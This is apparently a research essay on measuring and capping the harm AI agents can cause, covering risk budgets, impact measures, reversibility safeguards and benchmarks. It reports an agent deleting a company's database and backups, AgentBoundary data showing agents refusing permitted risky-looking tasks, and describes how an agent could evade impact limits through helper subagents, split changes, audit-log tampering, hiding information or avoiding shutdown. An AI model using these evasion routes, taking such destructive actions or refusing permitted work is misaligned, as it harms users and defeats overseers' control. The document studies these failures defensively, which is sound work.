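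This is a sensible unit for accounting, but a safety limit also has to account for when someone can intervene. If a script sends 10,000 emails before a person or another program can stop it, counting each email as a separate action implies 10,000 chances to intervene that don't exist. For oversight, one action should include everything the agent sets in motion before somebody could stop it. The unit therefore depends on how fast the oversight is as well as on the agent.

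Copies of an agent raise the same issue, since they can all act before anyone retrains them. Westover's notes suppose that retraining takes about one to three months. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and can lose up to £5 on each, it could lose between £150,000 and £450,000 in that time. A thousand copies could lose between £150 million and £450 million with the same limit on each decision.

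Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of losing £1,000. If their faults are independent, about ten fail and the total loss rarely exceeds £20,000. If they all share one fault, there's a 1% chance of losing £1 million. The expected loss is £10,000 in both cases, so a limit on expected loss would allow both or neither. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove in a mathematical model that adding agents doesn't dilute the risk from an AI model they all share.

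Agents can also exceed a shared limit when none of them is at fault. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulate 50 purchasing agents, each of which may place orders of up to $50,000. The company is willing to risk $250,000 in a day. When a supplier's prices jump, it makes sense for every agent to buy at once. Every order passed its individual check, yet the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times its limit. With the same company limit, exposure reached 9.7 times the limit for 200 agents and 48 times for 1,000.

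### Budgets, review periods and speed limits

A cumulative budget limits the total directly. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's version, all the agents draw on one account, and a trusted program reserves part of the budget before each purchase goes through. Exposure stayed at about 0.48 times the company's limit for every number of agents tested, because the program overestimated most losses. It reserved 52% of each purchase's value, which the real loss would exceed only 5% of the time, while the average loss was 25%. The budget allowed all the routine purchases made before the price jump, but only 14% of the rush of purchases that followed.

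Chen proves a more general guarantee. Before each action, a safeguard makes a cautious estimate of the risk it would add compared with a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The safeguard allows the action only if the estimate fits within the remaining budget, then subtracts the estimate from that budget. Actions that reduce risk don't refill the budget. The total added risk has a 99% chance of staying within the budget if there's a 99% chance that every estimate is high enough.

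In Chen's scheme, the total charge need not depend on how the agent's activity is divided into actions. The charge can be based on the agent's cumulative exposure, so that each action costs the charge after it minus the charge before it. When these differences are added up, the intermediate values cancel, as they do in Christiano's sum. For example, if the charge is the square of the exposure divided by £100,000, one payment of £10,000 costs £1,000. Ten payments of £1,000 also cost £1,000 in total, with the first costing £10 and the last £190. This works only if all the payments go through the same account, so someone who wants to evade the limit has a reason to use several.

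A budget still depends on what its designers assume will happen next. In the example with 100 copies of a database, if they assume the agent will behave well afterwards, the first 99 deletions use almost none of the budget, and the data survives only if the last deletion is refused. If they assume the agent will probably continue deleting copies, the budget runs out earlier. The designers also have to decide when to renew the budget. A budget of £1,000 a day prevents a sudden large loss but allows £365,000 of losses in a year, so a company worried about slow damage also needs a yearly budget.

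Review periods limit how long an error can continue, but they work badly when harm happens quickly. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested a circuit breaker that stopped all the agents once their observed losses reached the company's limit. With instant information, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit. When the information was delayed by as long as the rush of buying lasted, losses reached 2.2 times the limit, which was little better than having no circuit breaker.

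Nagaraj and Lee go further and prove that no amount of monitoring reduces the risk of an irreversible disaster, but their proof relies heavily on the assumption that review can't intercept the irreversible action. The result is a good argument against relying on reviews after the event, but not against a budget that blocks the action beforehand.

Speed limits are easier to apply because they don't require anyone to estimate harm. Slowing the £5 agent from 1,000 decisions a day to 100 reduces its maximum loss over a month from £150,000 to £15,000. But Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's purchasing agents each had a speed limit, and together they still exceeded the company's limit. A speed limit therefore has to cover the whole group of agents. It is also crude, because a cancelled draft order and a signed contract count equally toward it.

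None of these remedies fully addresses Christiano's thousand small changes. If nobody recognises a change as harmful, it uses up none of the budget and passes every review, and a speed limit only delays the result. Westover's notes describe harm from many small steps as outside the scope of the high-stakes problem. Such harm therefore belongs to the low-stakes problem, where developers have to find a training objective that accounts for the harm even when people reviewing each step don't recognise it.

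## Whether an agent can satisfy the measure and defeat its purpose

An agent scored on how little harm it causes may learn to improve its score without reducing the harm. Sometimes the measure misses a kind of harm, so the agent can do damage and still score well. A measure can also reward new misbehaviour, causing the agent to do damage it otherwise would not have done.

Suppose the database agent loses a point for every change to the main database since this morning. It can delete the backups without losing points, because the measure doesn't cover them. It also has a reason to lock out a colleague who wants to correct a customer's address, because it would lose a point for her correction. Without the measure, the agent might still delete the backups, but it would have no reason to lock her out.

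Most of the known failures come from research on impact measures, which developers usually build into the agent's reward. Christiano's ρ is less exposed to these failures because it describes what the agent's surroundings allow rather than giving the agent a score to improve. But a developer who estimates lost utility or harm and blocks every action above a cap gives the agent much the same reason to look for gaps in the estimate.

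### Interference

An agent interferes when it prevents changes that people would otherwise have made, as the gridworld agents did when they took the sushi off the belt. In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a precise test for an incentive to interfere. The test removes the reward for the task and leaves only the reward for avoiding side effects. If the agent can then earn more reward than it would by following the default, it has an incentive to interfere.

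For example, suppose a colleague is about to archive a document, after which nobody can edit it. The agent's side-effect reward is the average of its ability to reach two future states, "editable" and "archived". Each step of delay in reaching a state multiplies the value for that state by 0.9. If the agent blocks her, the document is editable now (1) and the agent could archive it one step later (0.9), for an average of 0.95. If it leaves her alone, the two values are 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5. So the agent blocks her, even though none of its tasks involve the document.

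The repair by Krakovna and colleagues ignores future states that are out of reach by default, so the editable document now adds nothing to the score whether or not the agent blocks the colleague. Blocking her scores 0.45 and leaving her alone scores 0.5. They prove that the repair removes the incentive to block her in any deterministic environment.

The repair requires someone to specify the default. If "doing nothing" means the agent is switched off, people would probably notice, and might restart it or do the work themselves. The agent would have to predict these reactions to work out its score.

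### Offsetting

Offsetting happens when an agent undoes the effects of its own earlier actions. Suppose the database agent earns 10 points for rescuing an archive from a failing disk, and loses 1 point for every hour in which the world differs from one where it did nothing all day. The archive is lost in that other world, so the agent ends with −14 points if it keeps the archive for 24 hours, but with 9 if it deletes the archive after the first hour.

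*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) attributes this to designers rewarding the completion of a task but rarely its consequences. Here, the designer wanted the archive to survive but rewarded only the rescue.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive, because the rescued archive becomes part of the baseline. But some offsetting is useful. For example, an agent that opened a door on its way to the store should close it before the wind knocks over a vase.

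| Baseline | After saving a vase from a conveyor belt | After opening the door |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing since the start | Puts the vase back to be broken | Closes the door |
| Doing nothing at the latest step | Leaves the vase safe | Leaves the door open |

Each baseline handles one of the two cases correctly. Lindner and colleagues explain that the cases differ because opening the door was only a means to complete the task, whereas keeping the vase intact was the task's goal.

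In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), suggested returning to the first baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. If the archive earned the agent 2 points an hour, the agent would keep it. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also outweigh other damage, that many tasks have no moment of completion, and that an agent that earns points every hour has a reason to avoid being switched off.

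As an alternative when rewards are rare, Vika suggests restarting the do-nothing comparison each time the agent earns one. The new baseline then includes the rescued archive, but also any damage the agent did on the way to the reward.

Lindner and colleagues would prefer a baseline that uses a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The agent would be free to undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. This approach needs an accurate graph, and they could only explain how to apply it to tasks with a definite goal. Researchers don't seem to have settled on a better baseline since. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still compares each action with doing nothing at the latest step, and counts only losses.

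### Delayed effects

Inaction rollouts, which predict what would happen if the agent did nothing more, catch only some delayed effects. AUP compares the predicted futures with and without the action at a single moment, so a seven-day rollout would miss a deletion the agent scheduled for the eighth day.

Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all future steps, giving later steps less weight. If each day counts 1% less than the day before, a permanent loss that starts in eight days keeps 92% of its weight, but one that starts in a year keeps less than 3%. An agent could therefore still hide a lot of damage by delaying it.

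These predictions can also exaggerate harm. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to jump. The prediction assumes that the agent does nothing after take-off, so it can't plan its landing, and the jump looks like a fall. Similarly, an agent that moves records by deleting the old copies and then reconnecting the new ones would appear to intend to leave the new ones disconnected.

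One suggestion is to predict what the agent would really do next. Naiff and Goel discuss a similar idea, in which the agent commits to a plan of fixed length and the measure scores the whole plan. But the agent has a reason to offset its effects within the plan, and the measure misses whatever happens after the plan ends. Naiff and Goel think this could be a reasonable compromise, because offsetting over a few minutes is often useful, as when an agent closes a door it opened. Reversing older changes is more dangerous, because people may have made decisions that rely on them.

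Even when the prediction is correct, the open door problem remains. In one of Vika's examples, a car accelerates towards a pedestrian at a red light. The measure penalises the agent for the predicted collision when the car accelerates, but gives it no reason to brake afterwards.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should be a safe policy, and doing nothing was not safe for the car on the winding road. An earlier starting point doesn't always help, because an agent may take over a car that is already moving. Suppose doing nothing would injure four people. A measure that counts only losses relative to doing nothing would then score a swerve that injured two of the four as zero, even if the agent could have braked safely.

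Vika instead thinks the baseline is meant to filter out effects the agent didn't cause, so it should describe what happens by default, even if the default is terrible. This works well for deciding what the agent caused, but it doesn't help limit damage, because a terrible default allows the agent to do a great deal of damage without exceeding the limit.

It's hard to write a safe baseline for every task, so in the discussion of Vika's post, Turner suggested training a less capable policy that behaves normally and using it as the baseline. The agent could then repeat any of that policy's mistakes without a penalty. Another commenter suggested comparing the result with the current state of the world. Turner replied that this would give the agent strong incentives to avoid shutdown, because it is running now and switching it off would count as a huge change.

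Nayebi's agent instead proposes an action by default and waits for a person's approval. This suits an office assistant better than a self-driving car, since waiting on a motorway can be as dangerous as doing nothing. His guarantee that people benefit overall also assumes that switching the system off at the start does no harm on average.

Comparing outcomes with inaction causes a different problem in chaotic environments, where a tiny change now makes a large difference later. A robot crossing a room may change next month's weather. Lindner and colleagues point out that a heavy penalty on such differences stops the agent from moving, while a light one allows real damage, because the measure can't distinguish a shower from a hurricane. A better predictor makes this worse, because it traces more of the consequences of each movement.

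They recommend comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed, because crossing a room hardly changes the chance of rain on any one day. In 2021 they knew of no working method based on this idea.

### Clinging to the status quo and using other people

A measure of an agent's impact has to either count or exclude people's reactions to what the agent does. Suppose the agent emails a colleague to say that a folder contains only duplicates, and she deletes it. If the measure excludes her reaction, it assigns the email no impact, even if the agent was lying. The agent can therefore satisfy the measure while getting her to delete the folder, which researchers call *scapegoating*.

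If the measure counts everything a person does in response to the agent, the agent loses points when it sends her an honest report and she decides to reorganise her files. The easiest way to protect its score may be to keep information from her or restrict what she can do. Researchers call this behaviour *clinginess*.

Some measures of harm have the same weakness. Direct harm leaves out effects that pass through a particular person, so it could count Alice's theft even though Eve repaid Bob. But a cap on direct harm that left out the colleague's reaction would allow the lie about the duplicates. Christiano's definition does better because it assumes that an aligned system takes over after the email. The lie then counts as little harm if there is time to warn her, and as the loss of the whole folder if there isn't.

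One repair is to count people's reactions but also treat any restriction on people as a large impact. Freezing everyone in place would then get a high score, and the agent might simply avoid influencing people. But the measure would still need to distinguish a threat from useful advice, since either may cause someone to delete a file. It's hard to see how a formula could do this without a standard for which kinds of influence are acceptable, and impact measures are meant to avoid such value judgements.

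### Subagents

An agent can also build something to act for it. AUP counts a second agent's abilities only if they help or hinder the first.

Stuart Armstrong explored this loophole in *Subagents and impact measures*. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to press a red button eight steps away, and each step of delay multiplies the goal's value by 0.9. The agent's attainable utility is 0.43. If it builds a helper that stands beside the button and obeys orders, it could have the button pressed in one step, which raises its attainable utility to 0.9 and incurs a penalty of 0.47. But if the agent programs the helper to ignore all orders and stay out of the way when the agent heads for the button, the attainable utility stays at 0.43 and the penalty is zero. The agent can then do nothing forever without penalty while the helper pursues the task by any means.

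If the measure also predicts a period of inaction, the helper can't behave well in the prediction and badly in reality, because the real agent is doing exactly what the prediction assumes. The helper has to leave the measured ability unchanged, but it can still gain other kinds of power.

Armstrong says that subagents let an agent become stronger than the penalty should allow, but not weaker. This undermines AUP more than relative reachability, because AUP is meant to keep the agent's power low, while relative reachability only penalises losing options. Naiff and Goel add that a powerful agent can also defeat relative reachability. An agent that controls every server in a company can delete almost anything and still restore it. A measure based on the state of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of measurements, doesn't have the subagent problem, because it doesn't depend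 on who caused a change.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) depends on what the agent could do in future, so an agent can lower its score by restricting its own future choices, without using a second agent. For example, it could write a script that makes payments automatically and then have itself locked out of the payment system.

One proposed repair uses the agent's own task as the only auxiliary goal. An agent wants power because it helps with the task, so any useful gain should appear in the score. The repair gives up much of the protection for things the task doesn't involve, such as vases. An agent building a helper can also still evade the measure by programming the helper to lose one step if it is finished on time, but not if it is finished a step late. Continuing to build and pausing for a step then lead to equally good results, so the measure shows no gain in power from building.

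Nayebi addresses this more directly by requiring every agent the system creates to have the same values. In order of priority, these are deferring to people, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, keeping impact low and doing the task. This would rule out Armstrong's helper, as long as the system recognises that it is creating an agent. Recognising this is easy when a command starts a new program, but harder with a script, a persuaded employee or a boulder rolling towards a button.

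He also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break these rules, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, but a helper could wait until the check is over.

The framework includes a limit on the probability of failure when the system learns the five values imperfectly, but the limit is too weak to be much use for tasks with many steps. Its conditions can hold only if each step counts for less than a tenth as much as the one before, and the limit then grows more than tenfold with every extra step.

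### What the score leaves out

An agent can also satisfy a measure by doing damage that the measure treats as small. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and loses points for every tonne of waste. If one reaction releases 5 tonnes of oxygen and another releases 1 tonne of poison for the same amount of product, the system chooses the second. Changing the weight on waste doesn't help, because the poisonous reaction scores better at every weight above zero until the weight is so high that the plant shuts down.

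The same measure discourages good side effects. If the system found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, it would lose points for using it. Counting only losses would fix this but would bring back the problem with the off switch.

AUP can also miss damage far from the agent. In the discussion of Vika's post, Turner pointed out that AUP wouldn't register a vase broken on the other side of the planet, because the agent's own ability to achieve its goals would hardly change. Turner thought that fully preventing side effects would require some information about what things are and how much people care about them.

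Developers could put that information into the scoring functions used in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which adjusts the penalty's weight automatically and guarantees a limit on how often violations occur. This addresses the problem of choosing the weight, but not the problem of the chemical plant, because the guarantee depends on scores that could be the same for poison and oxygen.

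Naiff and Goel suggest learning a measure of impact from human ratings. They think this is easier than learning what people value, because people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it's a big event. Where people disagree about impact, the agent could use the highest rating anyone gives. Overestimating impact makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous. They warn that the agent may learn to exploit errors in the ratings.

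### Splitting a large change

An agent that knows the limit can break a forbidden change into permitted steps. If each action may have an impact of at most 5, the agent can still make a change with an impact of 80 by taking 20 steps of 4. If the baseline moves forward at every step, each step's change becomes part of the baseline for the next.

A penalty works better than a cap against an agent that splits a large effect into small pieces, because each piece still adds to the penalty. But if the measure ignores very small effects, so that the agent isn't penalised every time it moves the air, the agent can avoid the penalty by making each piece small enough to be ignored.

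Naiff and Goel describe penalizing the agent at each step for the increase in its distance from the baseline. If later steps count as much as earlier ones, the penalties add up to the final distance, however many steps the agent took. The 20 steps of 4 would therefore add up to 80, and a limit of 10 on the total would stop the agent after two steps.

Measuring only the end state misses harm done earlier. An agent could take a hospital's records offline for a week and restore them just before the final measurement, and the total would be zero. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, the agent also has a reason to undo its good work.

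### Tampering with the record of harm

A system that learns about harm from data depends on whatever records the harm, a problem Bengio and colleagues discuss for their guardrail. One theory might define "harm" as the loss of records, and another as the audit log showing a loss. While the log works, the two theories make identical predictions, so no amount of data from that period can show which one the developers meant.

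Suppose the guardrail gives the first theory a probability of 1% and the second 99%. The agent proposes to disable the log and delete the records. The first theory predicts that this will certainly cause harm, and the second predicts that it will cause none. The average risk is therefore 1%, and a guardrail with a 5% limit on the average would allow the action. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate from any plausible theory would block it, provided the first theory counts as plausible.

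If the agent succeeds even once, the records are gone but the log shows no loss. The second theory predicted that log entry. If the first theory gave it a probability of 1%, the probability of the first theory falls from 1% to about 0.01%. With the plausibility threshold α at 0.001 (0.1%), the guardrail then drops the first theory, which is correct, and allows the same action again. An ordinary fault in the log could have the same effect.

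Bengio and colleagues reply that the guardrail only has to prevent the first case of tampering. As long as the log has never failed, the probability that both theories stay in the plausible set approaches 1 as α approaches 0. If the correct theory counts tampering itself as harm, the guardrail can block every first attempt.

This is a good reply, but a very small α makes the guardrail too cautious, as in the bandit experiment, where the safest guardrails rejected almost every action. The guardrail also has to detect tampering in advance. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop the agent that proposes the actions from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimates.

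The danger is greater when an agent calculates its own impact score. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent could make its predictions less accurate so that harmful plans appear harmless. They think the incentive to do this is stronger than the incentive to corrupt a reward signal, because an agent with a falsely low impact score is free to pursue its real goal. In 2023 they found very little research on the problem.

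### When loopholes matter less

Nobody has found a measure that prevents all of these strategies, but a measure can still be useful. In the discussion of Vika's post, Turner distinguished two purposes of impact measures, stopping advanced AI systems from seizing power and preventing ordinary side effects such as broken vases. An agent that breaks a vase because nobody told it to be careful isn't trying to get around the measure. The SafeLife agents did less damage when they had to preserve one meaningless goal, and none of them responded by building a helper.

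An agent can defeat the measure's purpose without intending to cheat, and how likely this is depends on how hard it searches for high-reward plans. Suppose 10,000 plans pass the measure, and ten of them are harmful plans that the measure wrongly scores as safe. An agent that chose at random would pick a harmful plan 0.1% of the time. Harmful plans may earn more reward, though, because they aren't limited by the restrictions that the other plans meet. If those ten have the highest rewards, an agent that always takes the highest-reward plan will choose one of them every time. A quantilizer that picked at random from the 1,000 highest-reward plans would choose a harmful one 1% of the time.

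Training can carry out the same search, because developers who reward an agent over millions of attempts for good results with a low impact score may select for whatever gaps the measure has. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a high score as a sign that the agent should ask a person for feedback, instead of as a penalty. This makes the exact weight on the score less important and gives the agent less incentive to exploit gaps in the measure, unless it learns that asking takes time or reduces its reward.

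The other defence is to make the limit one safeguard among several. Nayebi proves that no general check is possible, so he recommends probabilistic guarantees together with layers of incentives, detection and response. If an impact measure misses 10% of harmful actions and a human reviewer independently misses 10%, only 1% get past both. But if both rely on the same false log entry, the figure could be as high as 10%. The safeguards therefore need different sources of information, and the agent mustn't be able to interfere with all of them.

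Defenders can also point out that researchers have found loopholes in these measures and changed the designs to remove them. Developers could do the same with a working agent, as long as they notice when it uses a loophole and the first use does limited damage. But an agent that could cause a catastrophe in one action might do so the first time it uses a loophole, before developers can fix it.

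## Whether the limit can be measured and enforced on working agents

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database and its backups at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted everything in nine seconds with a single call to Railway, the cloud provider that stored the data. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the company's customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

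The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the agent guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The volume held the live data and the backups, and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation before deleting it. The newest backup the company could find was three months old, so staff began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed instead of checking. A model's account of its own reasons isn't reliable evidence, but the facts about the volume and the backups don't depend on it.

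A less well-documented case involves many small deletions. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, erased a developer's files at that speed, or about 470 files a second. A person watching would have had little chance to save most of them.

### What a safeguard would have needed to know

Suppose PocketOS had used a safeguard that checked each action before the agent took it. The four definitions would have required slightly different information.

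| Definition | What the safeguard needed to know about the deletion |
|---|---|
| Lost expected utility | The chance that the volume held live data, the value of that data, and how much an aligned system could rebuild |
| Harm compared with a default | The same chance and value, what would have happened if the agent had stopped and asked for help, and who would repair the damage |
| Change in what remains achievable | Whether the agent could still restore the data afterwards |
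| Probability of a harmful event | The chance of deleting live records that nobody could restore |

All four depend on what the volume held and where the backups were. Suppose the data was worth £500,000 and the limit was an expected loss of £1,000 per action. A safeguard that estimated a 1% chance of losing the data would calculate an expected loss of £5,000 and block the deletion, but with an estimate of 0.1% it would calculate £500 and allow it.

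The choice of definition matters less here than in the archive examples, because nobody else was about to delete the data and the deletion had no benefit that could offset the loss. A guardrail that used the most cautious plausible theory might have blocked the deletion, but only if one of its theories was that the two environments shared a volume. The agent could have checked the volume's identity first, which would have been far easier than estimating the value of the company's records.

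### Scoring whether an action can be undone

A safeguard doesn't need to estimate the value of the records if it checks only whether somebody could undo the action. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built one in *POLAR* for agents that use software tools. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. When the agent proposes an action, the safeguard looks for a sequence of actions that would undo it and scores each step from 0 to 1.

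| How the effect can be reversed | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | w |
| Another tool reverses it if some condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool partly reverses it, at some cost | w × (1 − loss) |
| Nothing reverses it, or it affects something outside the system | 0 |

Here w is the person's confidence in the entry, and the loss is a number between 0 and 1. For example, if staff can cancel a booking for a small fee, w might be 0.9 and the loss 0.05, which gives a score of 0.855. The sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps, and the safeguard blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

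Kang and colleagues tested the safeguard with six language models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and company. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on the airline tasks, which were scored from 0 to 1. Most models did worse on the shop tasks, where GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. For this model, the safeguard most often blocked the tool for returning delivered items, although customers can legitimately ask for a return that the shop can't easily reverse.

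The experiment doesn't show that scoring reversibility works better than refusing more often. In one comparison on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues removed the entries the safeguard used to find ways to undo changes, so it blocked nearly all changes. The average score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. They also measured completed tasks rather than harm, and nobody labelled the blocked actions as harmful or harmless.

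POLAR's safeguard could also have failed at PocketOS. If the person who wrote the entries believed that backups could restore a deleted volume, the deletion would have scored well. The safeguard checks whether the action appears to be reversible, but it doesn't test the reversal.

*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) uses simpler labels. Every tool in its simulated office either computes something, reads data, makes a correctable change or makes an irreversible one. Sending an email belongs to the last group because the recipient may already have read it. The agent must propose any such action and wait for the user to confirm it. Training made small models much better at the tasks, but the habit of asking for confirmation only partly carried over to unfamiliar tools.

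The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has a similar label for destructive tools, but the label is advisory, so an agent can ignore it. Kovalenko and Redchych also cite a census of 98,291 tools, which found that such labels are common but too coarse to describe what a call does.

### Permission and apparent risk

A user may want an irreversible action, and a reversible one may be forbidden, so an agent has to work out which actions it has permission to take. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,000 sets of four related tasks. The tasks in each set use the same tools and similar steps, but one is ordinary permitted work, one looks risky but is permitted, one looks routine but is forbidden, and one is openly harmful. The agent may discover what is permitted only after it has started, for example when a file names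 its owner.

Yang and colleagues tested 17 combinations of models and agent software. The table gives four of the results.

| Model | Risky-looking permitted tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with its refusals removed | 90.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5 failed most of the permitted tasks that looked risky, even though its result in the last column is nearly perfect. Some models failed such tasks because they were bad at the work rather than cautious. But in 16 of the 17 combinations, when an agent failed only one task in a matched pair of permitted and forbidden tasks, it was usually the permitted one. Results also depended on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 completed 36.6% of the risky-looking permitted tasks in one agent program and 28.1%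 in another, so developers need to test the complete agent.

Yang and colleagues also trained a smaller model to correct an agent's reasoning just before it acts. Across ten combinations, the share of risky-looking permitted tasks that agents completed rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points. Safety on the routine-looking forbidden tasks rose by an average of 5.4 points and fell in only two combinations. For GPT-5.5, however, the correction left safety on the forbidden tasks unchanged at 99.5%, while safety across all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. That is an increase from about 24 unsafe runs to about 180 in 4,000 tasks.

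The scores came from automatic judges, which rated each run's safety from 0 to 3 and passed any run that scored at least 2. Human ratings were within one point of the automatic ones 96.7% of the time, but a one-point difference can turn a pass into a fail.

A high pass rate is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If an agent passes 1,000 independent tests without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without an error. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the tests.

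### Adjusting the penalty after each loss

Instead of settling the limit before deployment, developers could adjust it while the agent works. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the variant of AUP mentioned earlier, does this with scores from a panel of evaluators, which can be language models weaker than the agent. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ × (sum over i of |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a0)|).

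U is the agent's own score for action a in situation s, q_i is the score from evaluator i, and a0 is a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The evaluators don't have to agree about what the agent should do. An action gets a large penalty if they score it very differently from the default.

After each action, somebody or something measures the loss ℓ, a number between 0 and 1, and the system updates λ:

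λ[t+1] = λ[t] + η × (ℓ[t] − α).

Here α is the average loss the developer will accept, and η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose α is 0.05 and η is 0.1. A loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and each action without a loss lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen such actions therefore offset one loss, so λ stays level if one action in 20 causes a loss. If losses are more frequent, λ rises and the agent becomes more cautious.

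The theorem follows from adding up these adjustments. After n actions, λ has changed by η times the difference between the total loss and nα. Let λ_max be a value at which the penalty is large enough to make the agent always choose the default. If the default never causes a loss, λ can't rise more than one adjustment above λ_max, which limits the total loss as well. If λ starts at λ_0, no higher than this ceiling, then

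average loss ≤ α + ((λ_max − λ_0)/η + 1)/n.

For example, if λ_max is 1, λ_0 is 0 and η is 0.1, the last term is 11/n. With a 5% target, the average loss is at most 16% after 100 actions and about 5.1% after 10,000. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

The theorem assumes the evaluators always score other actions differently from the default. If they all give a harmful action the same score as the default, its penalty is zero and no value of λ can stop it. The developers also have to observe every loss. If they learn of each loss up to D actions late, the limit on the total loss rises by D, so a long delay can allow many more losses.

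The researchers tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for unethical choices such as lying and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each with a different ethical concern, evaluated its options. A choice counted as a violation only if a less harmful option was available. The table gives averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

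| Target for violations | Actual violations | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the least harmful option | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No limit | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a 15% target, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations than the unrestricted agent and earned about the same reward. Stricter targets reduced the reward more, and the average for the 5% target was slightly above the target, which the theorem allows in a short run. In a separate coding experiment, weaker evaluators also kept an agent's deliberate sabotage close to the chosen rate, but the agent solved fewer problems.

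These results are good evidence that the method can control frequent, visible violations. But the researchers acknowledge that it controls a long-run rate and is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. They recommend using it alongside safeguards that check each action.

The update rule makes this weakness worse. Because λ falls after every safe action, a long record without a disaster makes the agent less cautious. Suppose an agent would delete the company's database once in 10,000 actions and do no other harm. With a 5% target, λ would fall to zero and stay there, and the agent would meet the target easily even as it deleted the database. (Unless the developer stops λ at zero, it becomes negative, and the agent then earns a bonus for the actions that worry the evaluators.)

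A stricter target doesn't solve the problem, because if a loss of 1 means losing a database worth £1 million, a target of 0.001 still permits an average loss of £1,000 per action. The system also becomes more cautious only after it observes a loss, which would have been too late for PocketOS.

### Predicting harm from past behaviour

Developers might reasonably expect an agent that behaves well through months of testing to behave well after deployment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* examines how much of this expectation can be proved. It assumes that the agent has an internal causal model of the world and takes the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. Observers can see the agent's actions and their outcomes, but not its model. The paper also assumes that the agent is *grounded* in the test environment, meaning that its model correctly predicts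 the effects of every action there.

Suppose a medical agent chooses between treatments A and B, and a hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug. The second drug fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of test patients had naturally. Two internal models fit all the test data equally well.

| Recovery rate the agent expects | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
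| Test patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An agent with the first model would choose B for the new patients, and an agent with the second would choose A. Observing more patients of the same kind could not reveal which model the agent has.

The main theorem gives the exact condition for observers to rule out a choice. In this example, 40% of test patients had the relevant blood pressure and recovered on B, so B's recovery rate among the new patients must be at least 40%. On A, 20% had that blood pressure and recovered. Another 60% had a different blood pressure, and the data don't show how they would respond to A if their blood pressure changed. A's recovery rate could therefore be as high as 80%, which is above B's minimum of 40%, so observers can't rule out A. They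 can't rule out B either, by the same reasoning.

The result could be different if 95% of the test patients had naturally had the relevant blood pressure. Suppose 80% of those patients recovered on B and 20% on A. Across all test patients, B's recovery rate would then be at least 76% and A's at most 24%, so a grounded agent would never choose A. Testing therefore gives more assurance when the new situation was already common in the tests.

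A second theorem covers changes that nobody can describe in advance. If the agent knows that part of its environment has changed, but the observers know nothing about how it changed, they can't rule out any action, however much test data they have. A limit on the agent's harm then has to include the harm from every action it could take.

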